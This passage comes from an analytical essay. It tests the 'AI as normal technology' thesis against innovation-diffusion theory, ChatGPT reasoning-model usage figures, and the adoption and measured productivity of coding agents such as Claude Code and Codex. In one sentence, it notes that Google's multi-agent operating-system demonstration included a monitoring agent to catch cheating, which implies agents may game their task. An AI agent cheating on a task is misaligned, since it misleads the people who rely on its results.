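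In a note to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they adapted their framework from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which is associated with the sociologist Everett Rogers, and were also influenced by Jeffrey Ding's work on technology and competition between states. They do not rely on Schumpeter, so the mistake about him does not directly harm their argument. But there is an older reason to be careful with the sequence, which is that many of the anthropologists who studied diffusion denied that it was mere copying. Bronisław Malinowski called it "always a readaptation, a truly creative process", because people who take up a foreign tool change it and find new uses for it. On this view, some invention happens during diffusion, as it did when people used a text-completion service and then a chatbot for purposes that OpenAI had not planned.

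### Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model

The best-known alternative to a one-way sequence comes from the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), they argued that design is the central activity in innovation and that designers learn mostly from what goes wrong. They objected to the idea that innovation starts with scientific research and moves steadily through development and production to the market.

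Their "chain-linked model" still has a main line, which runs from a potential market through invention or an outline design, detailed design and testing, and redesign and production to distribution and marketing. Several other paths connect to this line.

Short feedback loops join each step to the one before, so designers return to the design when a test fails. Longer loops run from users and the market to every earlier step. OpenAI followed one of these longer loops when it used the prompts customers typed into the Playground directly to train its next model, not just to change the interface.

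Another set of paths connects the main line to research. When designers meet a problem, they first look for an answer in existing knowledge and turn to new research only if they cannot find one. They can draw on research at any point in the process. The making of InstructGPT fits this description closely. OpenAI had a model that followed instructions badly, and its researchers used an existing technique, learning from human preferences, to fix it. The fix made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. No ready answer was available, so Ouyang and colleagues experimented and found that they could reverse most of the decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the reinforcement learning.

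Kline and Rosenberg also allowed for research that leads directly to a new kind of product, which they considered rare but important. GPT-3 is a reasonable example. Finally, they drew paths from industry back to science, because companies supply instruments and pay for research in fields that matter to their products. OpenAI's subscription income helped pay for research in this way.

The model describes the origin of ChatGPT better than a linear sequence does, but its arrows run in almost every direction, so it can fit nearly any history. It also gives no indication of how long any path takes or which paths will delay the others. Forecasters need this information, and a simple sequence with a duration for each stage is at least an attempt to provide it.

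### Did anyone believe in the linear model?

The British historian David Edgerton thinks the critics were attacking a position almost nobody had held. In his 2004 essay *"The Linear Model" Did Not Exist*, he argued that scholars of innovation had largely constructed the model themselves, as a simplistic contrast to their own more complicated accounts. People who ran industrial research knew that most new products did not begin in a university laboratory. Even Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator whom many name as the model's author, had made more limited claims for basic research in his 1945 report.

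Godin agrees that Bush did not author the linear model, but thinks the model existed and still influences policy. Maclaurin's 1953 chain, which starts with pure science, is hard to dismiss as an invention of later critics. Godin also quotes the economist Vernon Ruttan, who wrote in 1959 that most social scientists would probably accept the sequence of invention, innovation and technological change. Edgerton may still be right about how managers and scientists thought in practice, since a sequence in an economics journal is weak evidence of how laboratories were run.

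The two historians disagree less once we separate two sequences that Godin distinguishes. The first runs from basic research through applied research to development and explains where inventions come from, while the second runs from invention to diffusion and explains how they spread. Edgerton objects to the first. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI methods come from pure science, and their stages descend from the second. Kline and Rosenberg's evidence about the role of research therefore affects their account less than the evidence that users change a technology while it spreads.

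### Kinds of activity or an order in time

Narayanan and Kapoor have an obvious reply to that evidence too, since their account already includes a feedback loop from adoption to innovation. The fact that OpenAI learned from its customers is therefore not enough to refute them.

They use the loop to argue that slow adoption will hold back the development of AI, but in this case the loop did not depend on wide adoption. OpenAI improved its models with prompts from a modest number of early users, many of them on a waitlist, less than two years after it first offered access. It did not have to wait for law firms or hospitals to change how they worked. Slow diffusion can delay invention only where developers need experience from wide or consequential use, as with self-driving cars. Requests typed to a language model were easy to collect, and poor answers were mostly harmless.

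The stages follow one another in time only within a single version of a product, since somebody has to train a model before anybody can use it. Over several versions they overlap. People were using one model while OpenAI trained the next on their prompts, and by 2022 the company was doing research, product design and customer service all at once. The 2025 guide has a later example, in which OpenAI's engineers were working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit its models to tasks such as personalised advice on pesticides. The engineers were developing a product and helping people adopt it at the same time.

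The stages work better as kinds of activity than as a sequence, though InstructGPT is hard to classify. It was a new model made with a new combination of methods, which counts as invention under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Yet its main achievement was to make GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use and more dependable, and Narayanan and Kapoor class the gap between capability and reliability as a problem of the product stage. Other scholars define the stages differently. Godin (2008) notes in *Innovation* that mid-twentieth-century sociologists used "innovator" for the first person to use an invention, and that official surveys now count a firm as innovative if it adopts existing technology. Because definitions differ, the same event could count as innovation in one study and diffusion in another.

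The forecast of slow change depends most on the claim that AI's effects come from its deployment. That claim could be true even if invention, product design and early adoption all happened at once, so these disputes over where one stage ends and the next begins do not affect it.

In the earlier thirty-year illustration, if all the work before the twenty years of adaptation runs in parallel, it takes five years instead of ten, and the full effect arrives after twenty-five years. The path from GPT-3 to ChatGPT is good evidence that overlap can save time in this way. It isn't evidence about the twenty years of adaptation, because OpenAI could build and improve ChatGPT without waiting for firms or laws to adapt.

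## Reasoning models in ChatGPT: instant upgrades and slow use

By August 2024 ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users, and OpenAI could change the model behind it in a day. This suggests an objection to the forecast that AI will diffuse slowly. Factories had to install electric motors one building at a time, but a new model inside a popular product reaches all of its users at once, so diffusion seems to happen overnight.

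Reasoning models are a good test of the objection because OpenAI has released figures on how many people used them. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics, programming and planning, but slower, sometimes by several minutes. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and free users could choose one from the end of January 2025. Paying users had to pick the model from a menu with names like "o4-mini-high", and free users had to press a separate button.

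### The automatic switcher

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with an automatic switcher that sent harder messages to a reasoning model. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, the share had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

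In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that less than 1% of users used reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. Altman gave that figure for free users only, who had had access for about six months, but it is roughly right for all users. The Information reports that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users, or 5%, were paying at around this time. If free and paying users were equally likely to be active on a given day, the overall share using reasoning models before GPT-5 was at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 7%, or 1.3%. Afterwards it was 0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 24%, or about 8%.

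Reasoning models had existed for months before a change to the product raised their use about sixfold within days. The bottleneck was therefore in the product stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the episode this way, calling GPT-5's switcher "a big deal for everyday users" and seeing GPT-5 as part of a wider shift among AI companies from building models to building products.

But the same figures show that slow use is weak evidence that people are slow to change their habits. Much of the obstacle before August 2025 was a confusing menu, though an observer at the time might have concluded that people would need years to get used to reasoning models. However, Altman's later figures presumably include people whose messages the switcher sent to a reasoning model without their asking, so the figures do not measure how many people had decided to use one.

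### Why OpenAI withdrew it

The switcher broke on its first day, and Willison quotes a post in which Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ordinary accounts without notice. Willison reports that after users complained, it promised to bring back GPT-4o for Plus subscribers.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got a fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's explanation is that most users did not want to wait. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cut the model's thinking short.

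Cost probably mattered as well. The fast model was also the cheapest in its series, and in August posts reproduced by Dataconomy (2025), Altman had already warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and predicted that the use of reasoning would "greatly increase". We can't tell from the outside how much of the reversal was due to impatient users and how much to expensive computing.

Paying users kept the switcher for longer. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and in March it moved automatic switching into a settings menu. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a single model that gave paying users both quick and considered answers, with a slider to set how much it thought. Free users got a "Think" button. The Decoder doubted that more controls would help, since users had largely ignored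 the existing ways to switch models.

GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still thinking, so users wait less. Here later stages clearly influenced earlier ones, because OpenAI redesigned both the product and the model's behaviour around what people would tolerate.

The release notes give no usage figures for any of these changes. Daily use of reasoning by free users probably fell after December 2025, since it had been very low the last time they had to select it themselves. The switcher had made that choice for them, though they still had to wait while the model reasoned.

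### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the objection about overnight spread with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a capability by making it available. To judge whether the capability has diffused, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many people use it, for how long and for what.

*Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) measures the use of reasoning by how much text OpenAI's models produce while they think. Among Plus subscribers, who all pay the same price, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber. Among people whose employers paid for ChatGPT Enterprise and who used it at least monthly, 14% had never used reasoning.

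Totals can hide this unevenness. Companies used 320 times as many reasoning tokens in late 2025 as a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*. Tokens are the small units of text that models process. But reasoning models were only a few months old a year earlier, so the starting figure was close to zero. A small number of firms running long automated tasks could also account for much of the increase.

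What people use ChatGPT for matters especially for the economic forecast. About half of ChatGPT messages concerned work in June 2024, but only about 27% did by July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of an OpenAI study. The number of work messages still more than tripled over that period. A conversation about a recipe or a family problem may be valuable, but it does little to show that firms are changing how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about surveys of risky professions. Most doctors say they use AI, but that includes those who only use it to transcribe their notes.

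Agents, which carry out a task instead of just answering a question, require more from their users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 for tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reports that it peaked at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of all paying users, and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped for 10% of all weekly users, or 68 million people. A person involved in the project said people did not quite know what to do with it.

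Later agents have done much better. At the end of September 2026, the Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, together had more than 35 million weekly users. The Next Web (2026) had put them at 10 million in late July. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about two and a half times in the week after the company released GPT-5.6, the model that runs ChatGPT Work. The better model seems to have sped up adoption, but ChatGPT Work was also new that month, and Altman repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to try the agents. The 35 million still amounted to only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

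OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it could only go up. The increase in daily messages is better evidence of a learning curve, and suggests that individuals take months rather than decades to learn to use ChatGPT.

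### The first 100 million users

Narayanan and Kapoor call a popular chart the most misleading argument for rapid AI adoption. The chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix.

They object to the comparisons in the chart. A social network is of little use until your friends join, so it starts slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. Other apps have grown about as fast as ChatGPT, including Pokémon Go and Threads, though Threads later proved somewhat disappointing. Their more important objection is that two months is too short for people to change how they work, so the chart shows only how many were curious enough to try a free and much-discussed website.

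There was indeed a lull after the early rush. Sherwood News reported that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by more than 7% in June 2023 and the number of new users fell by almost a third. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users a year after the period in the chart. The comparison is rough because the 100 million was an outside estimate of monthly users, while the 200 million was OpenAI's count of weekly users.

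Growth then picked up again.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| End of July 2026 | over 1 billion |
| End of September 2026 | over 1.2 billion |

The first of these figures comes from Fortune (2024), the two for 2025 from Çıtak (2025), those for February and July 2026 from CTV News, and the last from Sina. ChatGPT gained about 43 million weekly users a month up to March 2025, but about 20 million a month between October 2025 and July 2026. It reached a billion weekly users that July, later than OpenAI had planned, and then appears to have gained 200 million in two months. Some of the change may come from what OpenAI counts, since the July figure included Codex and ChatGPT Work as well as the chatbot.

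The 2023 pause was therefore not a sign that ChatGPT was close to its ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about the bend in the curve now looks wrong. Their main objection to the chart still holds, because the longer series, like the original, counts anyone who uses the product once a week for any purpose.

### The buffer that users lost

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are right to feel that AI has arrived differently from earlier technologies. They first attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but later changed their minds.

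Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with home internet access in the 1990s. Many people could not afford a computer at first, and by the time prices fell they had practised at work or at a friend's house. The early internet was slow and had few websites, so users learned while it improved. Gradual deployment spared people from having to decide whether to use something they could not yet get. With AI, a new capability is available as soon as people hear about it, and they must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster but made it feel much faster.

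Some of the buffer may be coming back. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the technology writer Steve Newman argues that the period in which nearly everybody could use the best AI for $20 a month or less is ending, because agents use so much computing that demand has outgrown supply. Newman pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each. He expects the same capabilities to cost $20 a month within a year, but better ones to cost more by then.

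In October 2026, most paying ChatGPT users got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got the smaller GPT-6 Luna. DoNews (2026) reported in December that a little over 100 million of more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, so the great majority do not have the stronger model. This weakens the claim that the best models reach everyone overnight, although falling prices should keep the delay much shorter than it was for the personal computer.

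### Fast adopters

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that eager adopters set the pace and that employees can take up AI without waiting for their employers. Narayanan and Kapoor say the reply mostly does not engage with what they argued, and they promised to address the speed of diffusion in a later essay.

Uneven use among OpenAI's business customers gives his argument some support. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) compares these customers by the amount of text its models generate for each active user. In January 2026 firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much as typical firms, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI ranks firms by this same measure, but it didn't have to grow so quickly. If a few firms pull far enough ahead, they could change an industry while the typical firm is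 still experimenting. But the amount of text generated is only a rough guide to useful work, and the comparison doesn't show whether the leading firms have become more productive.

The history of reasoning models counts against the other half of his argument, because it shows that many individuals may not adopt AI even when they easily can. Free users of ChatGPT could use reasoning without paying or getting a purchasing committee's approval. They only had to wait longer for answers, yet fewer than 1% used it on a given day.

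### Upgrades that need no decision

A better objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some upgrades change what existing users get without any decision on their part. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's standard models in August 2026, it tested them on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model. Anyone who already asked ChatGPT such questions could benefit as soon as the new model arrived, and no organisation other than OpenAI had to act.

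The changes to ChatGPT differ in how much they ask of the user.

| Change | What users had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New default model, August 2026 | Nothing | Far fewer answers with factual errors |
| Automatic switcher, August 2025 | Wait longer for some answers | Daily use of reasoning rose to 7% of free users; withdrawn for them after four months |
| Optional reasoning models, 2024–2025 | Find the option, choose it and wait | Under 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers a day |
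| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Think of tasks to delegate, then check the results | Four million weekly users, then under one million |

Use was lower, or did not last, where people had to change their habits more. The products also differ in price, quality and other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in use is due to habit. But the table does suggest that "diffuses overnight" is accurate when a default improves, but not when people have to learn a new way of working.

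An automatic upgrade can only improve the ways people already use a product. Suppose AI tools account for 3.5% of work hours, the top of the range Narayanan cites, and a new model makes those hours 20% more productive. Total output then rises by 0.7%. If workers used AI for half their hours, the same upgrade would raise output by 10%.

This is a problem for the claim that the stages move independently. Slow diffusion may delay the effect of the first useful models, but once people have built AI into their work, later models can affect that work immediately. Similarly, a factory that already bought its electricity could benefit from a more efficient power station without moving any machines. New inventions should therefore take effect sooner as adoption deepens, at least when they improve existing uses.

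Part of the benefit still depends on users' habits. Someone who checks every figure ChatGPT gives them saves no time when the figures become more accurate, unless they also learn to check less. They may be right to learn this slowly, because ChatGPT can also get worse suddenly. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the model's thinking time for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting, and took more than three weeks to restore it.

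## Coding agents: abilities that waited for a product

OpenAI's automatic switcher raised the use of reasoning models that had already existed for months. Boris Cherny, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, calls this kind of gap a "product overhang", meaning that a model can already do something but nobody has built the product that lets it do so. His example is Claude Code, which he created. It is a coding agent, a program in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little help from a person.

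Coding agents are a difficult case for the forecast that AI will diffuse slowly, because programmers adopted them quickly and their employers now spend billions of dollars on them. It has been harder to establish whether the agents make programmers more productive.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so developers add a scaffold to make it act. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaffold as the layer of code, prompts and tools around a model. Its example is Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents.

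Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the programmer's message and a list of available actions, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command in the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The model requests a search of the code, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model then requests a change to one file and a run of the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. If a test fails, the scaffold returns the error message and the model tries again. This continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the programmer steps in.

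The scaffold also supplies stored instructions. Anthropic writes a system prompt that the model receives in every session, and each team can add its own rules in a file named CLAUDE.md. *Boris Cherny*, a Chinese fan page that collects Cherny's advice, recommends adding a rule to this file after every mistake.

The model chooses the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. In *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2026), a podcast interview, the makers of Claude Code attribute much of its success to the terminal, where it can do anything an engineer can.

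Part of a scaffold makes up for weaknesses in the model, and a better model makes that part unnecessary. According to Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because the new model did what the deleted instructions asked for without being told.

### Product overhang and capability overhang

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls that coding products at the time were code editors or extensions to them, in which the model mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. To learn how to use Anthropic's API, he spent a couple of days on a small program that ran in the terminal, which saved him from designing an interface. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model wrote AppleScript, a language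 he did not know, to get the answer from his music player. The tool spread from the people who sat near him to much of the company within weeks. On the day he released a first version internally, 20% of Anthropic's engineers began using it.

Cherny also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model of the time, could manage "fancy autocomplete" at best. If so, the model had hardly any unused ability for a product to release. But the same model had found out what he was listening to in a way he would not have thought of. Perhaps people had judged the model by existing products, which used it for little more than autocomplete, and an overhang may be hard to see until somebody builds a product that uses it.

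Envisioning credits Cherny with the phrase "product overhang", which he uses for a feeling his team already had when he built the prototype. OpenAI prefers the term "capability overhang", which its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. This is broader than product overhang, which covers only delay at the product stage, because it also includes slow adoption and adaptation. If a firm buys a good coding agent but never changes how its teams work, OpenAI would count the lost value as capability overhang, even though the product exists.

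Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, nevertheless treats the gap mainly as a product design problem. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, she promised to turn Codex into a "proactive teammate" that works inside the tools developers already use. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products meant to close the gap, so they have a commercial reason to blame disappointing results on missing products rather than weak models.

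### Measuring an overhang

The most direct way to measure product overhang would be to keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold, but the best-publicised demonstrations change several things at once. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that the scaffold had specialised roles, including an agent to catch cheating. Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from a better model and how much from the effort of directing it. Cherny estimates that one part of the scaffold, a way for Claude to check its own work, makes the results two to three times better, but this is a rule of thumb from the product's creator.

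Another way to estimate capability overhang, in OpenAI's broad sense, is to compare heavy users with typical ones. OpenAI found a sevenfold difference in their use of reasoning. AI CERTs reports that in an OpenAI study of 9,000 workers, "frontier" workers sent six times as many prompts as the median employee. These comparisons probably exaggerate the overhang, because heavy users may have jobs that suit AI better, and sending six times as many prompts does not mean getting six times as much done.

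A third approach gives models several attempts at each problem. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, mostly in programming but also in reasoning, medicine and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers then estimated the score of an "oracle", an imaginary selector that knows in advance which model is most likely to get each question right. Picking the model with the best score on each question would exaggerate the gain, because the top scorer in ten attempts has often been lucky, so they estimated this bias and removed it. They also estimated the score if every model answered and a perfect judge, at no cost, picked a correct answer whenever there was one.

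| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average accuracy on all 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 40.8% | 82.4% |
| Oracle chooses the model | 49.0% | 88.8% |
| Every model tries once, perfect judge | 57.4% | 91.7% |
| Every model tries ten times, perfect judge | 74.2% | 95.2% |

Terminal-Bench, which sets agents tasks in a terminal, is the benchmark here that most resembles a coding agent's work.

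Fowler and colleagues report that the oracle cuts errors by 54% and that the judge, with ten tries per model, cuts them by 82%. They averaged the percentage reductions from each benchmark, so a benchmark on which the best model makes one mistake in a hundred counts as much as one on which it fails most of the time. The average accuracies imply smaller gains, with errors falling from 17.6 per hundred questions to 11.2 with the oracle (a 36% reduction) and to 4.8 with the judge (73%). The method in the last row of the table is also expensive, because it makes 210 attempts at every question. On Terminal-Bench it raises the cost per task from $2.61 to about $123, although the researchers expect that a less wasteful method could get similar gains at lower cost.

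These figures are upper limits, since neither the oracle nor the perfect judge exists. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that makes software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in the gap being large. Their results also don't measure how much a better scaffold would add, because they used the same simple one for all the agent tests.

The perfect judge is more realistic in programming than elsewhere, because a project's tests can do part of the judging. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 30% of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the product can identify the successful attempt, a model that usually fails becomes a dependable tool. Without a way to check, the customer gets a correct result only 30% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so ten attempts would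 help less than this.

### A fast case of adoption

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), and OpenAI's Codex followed that spring. A year later, Claude Code was producing 4% of the public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, according to *Head of Claude Code* (Lenny's Podcast). Its daily user count had doubled in a month.

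Revenue grew even more. The figures below are annualised, so they show what a year's revenue would be at the current rate. They come from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on whether Codex was overtaking Claude Code.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| February | about $2.5 billion |
| End of March | over $6 billion |
| End of April | over $10 billion |
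| June | over $14 billion |
| 10 August | $15.1 billion |

Revenue doubled roughly every seven weeks from February to June, then barely grew for a month. DoNews suggests that Anthropic had already won over the programmers who were easiest to convert, which would mean that Claude Code was approaching its ceiling, K in the logistic curve. But estimates by the data firm TickerTrends show Codex growing by 20.8% over four weeks that summer, against 5.2% for Claude Code. OpenAI also announced that Codex had passed 20 million weekly users in August, though its user counts often include ChatGPT Work. The ceiling for coding agents as a group was evidently higher, and competition may explain some of Claude Code's slowdown.

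Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies took 70% of the enterprise coding market, which barely existed two years earlier. But spending can grow without new users, because providers charge for the text that agents process. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, cite a report that one Meta employee used an average of 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

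Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft studied how Copilot CLI, a terminal agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, spread among the company's software engineers in early 2026. Their data covered everyone who was free to use it, including those who never did, whereas most earlier studies relied on surveys or on traces that AI tools leave in public code. The best predictor of whether engineers tried the agent was whether their colleagues used it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none had. Seniority and years at the company were much weaker predictors.

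This gives some support to Kent Beck's view that peers spread coding tools, though the researchers cannot rule out that similar engineers work near one another. Engineers who had used the older Copilot inside their code editors were more likely to try the new agent but had 12 to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar tool.

### Do the agents make programmers faster?

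METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with an agent that can search and edit files, run commands and correct its own work.

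The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and estimated it at +19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The programmers had predicted a saving of 24%. After the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, did no better.

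The programmers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing more code. Many earlier studies could have this problem. But 16 people is a small sample, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so some of the slowdown may have come from learning the tool. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to future models.

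METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

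METR (2026) regards these numbers as very weak evidence because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

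METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, since the missing people and tasks were those that AI was expected to help most. This is plausible, but programmers' reluctance to give up AI is better evidence of adoption than of productivity, because participants in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

The Microsoft study, by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, looks at later tools. It compares the output of engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot CLI in early January 2026 with an estimate of what they would have produced otherwise, based on colleagues who used neither. Over the next four months, the adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for inclusion in a project) than estimated, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could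 easily be chance. An earlier study of Cursor had found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

The tools were not assigned at random, so eager adopters may have been about to produce more anyway. The researchers checked for this by treating October 2025 as the rollout date and found no significant effect. They also acknowledge that Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages their use.

More pull requests may not mean more value. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains lasted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all rose several times faster than the gains did. Cherny described a similar problem at Anthropic to Fortune (2026). He said that once Claude Code had removed the bottleneck in writing code, reviewing it became the new bottleneck, followed by maintenance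 and security. Anthropic responded by having several instances of Claude review each change before a human approves it. For coding agents, the bottleneck moved from the product to how organisations check and maintain their software.

METR measured time per task and Microsoft counted finished changes, so METR's 19% slowdown and Microsoft's 24% gain shouldn't be read as a trend. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an older trial with 4,867 developers at several companies, which found an average gain of 26% from an AI assistant, mostly among junior developers. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures in the literature, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can raise productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet support any simple claim that holds in every context.

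### Overhang or unreliability?

A sceptic could explain this history without any overhang. On this view, people see a model do something impressive, assume it can do so regularly, and blame missing products when the ability fails to spread. They discover only later how often the model gets it wrong.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If an ability lacks only a product, building the right one around the existing model should make it useful. If the ability is unreliable, most of the benefit should come from a better model.

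Claude Code's origin fits the first prediction. Cherny built his prototype around a model Anthropic already had, and his colleagues started using the tool within weeks. But METR's first trial shows that enthusiasm for a tool does not prove that it makes people faster.

Later events fit the second prediction better. The agent in that trial had access to the programmers' files and terminal, and it still slowed them down. Claude Code had been on the market for a year before its revenue took off in the spring of 2026. Cherny told Platformer that the shift to having AI write all of a team's code had begun about six months earlier, long after the product's release. Better models are the most likely reason for the change, but the scaffolds also improved and users gained experience. No study separates these effects. If better models were the main reason, they sped up adoption, contrary to the claim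 that the stages move independently.

The answer probably also depends on the kind of software. Cherny has said that coding is "solved", by which he meant the kind he does himself, on small and fairly new codebases. He accepts that models still make mistakes on the large, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA. When he asked a couple of hundred start-up founders at Y Combinator, an investor in new companies, whether Claude Code wrote all their code, half raised their hands, but start-ups have little old code to break. There seems to have been an overhang in late 2024 for small new programs, but the models were not yet good enough for large old ones.

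### Why software may be unusual

Programmers can build their own tools, whereas factories that electrified had to wait for trained architects and engineers. Cherny was a typical user of the product he was inventing, and his first testers sat next to him. Anyone who uses a coding agent can write new instructions for it or ask it to build a missing tool. Programmers therefore already know how to do much of the co-invention.

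A machine can also check much of a programmer's work. DoNews observes that programmers have clear tasks, existing code and tests that show whether the AI has finished the job. These checks let the agent find and fix many of its mistakes before anyone sees them. Cherny says that Anthropic wanted its first product to involve coding partly because that would help it build better coding models, another case in which a later stage feeds back into invention.

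Even in coding, machine checks miss problems that nobody thought to test for. The projects in METR's first trial also had strict standards that went well beyond passing tests. The rise in bugs and incidents that Faros AI recorded suggests that many mistakes still get through.

Cherny considers software engineering an early indicator of what will happen everywhere else. Yet he compares AI to the tractor, which an Iowan invented in the 1890s but which did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers had to learn to drive them, and a tractor that worked for wheat might not work for corn. He expects AI to go through the same stages on "a speed run". Other professions may find it harder to match that pace because a lawyer, for instance, cannot run a command to find out within seconds whether a contract will hold up in court.

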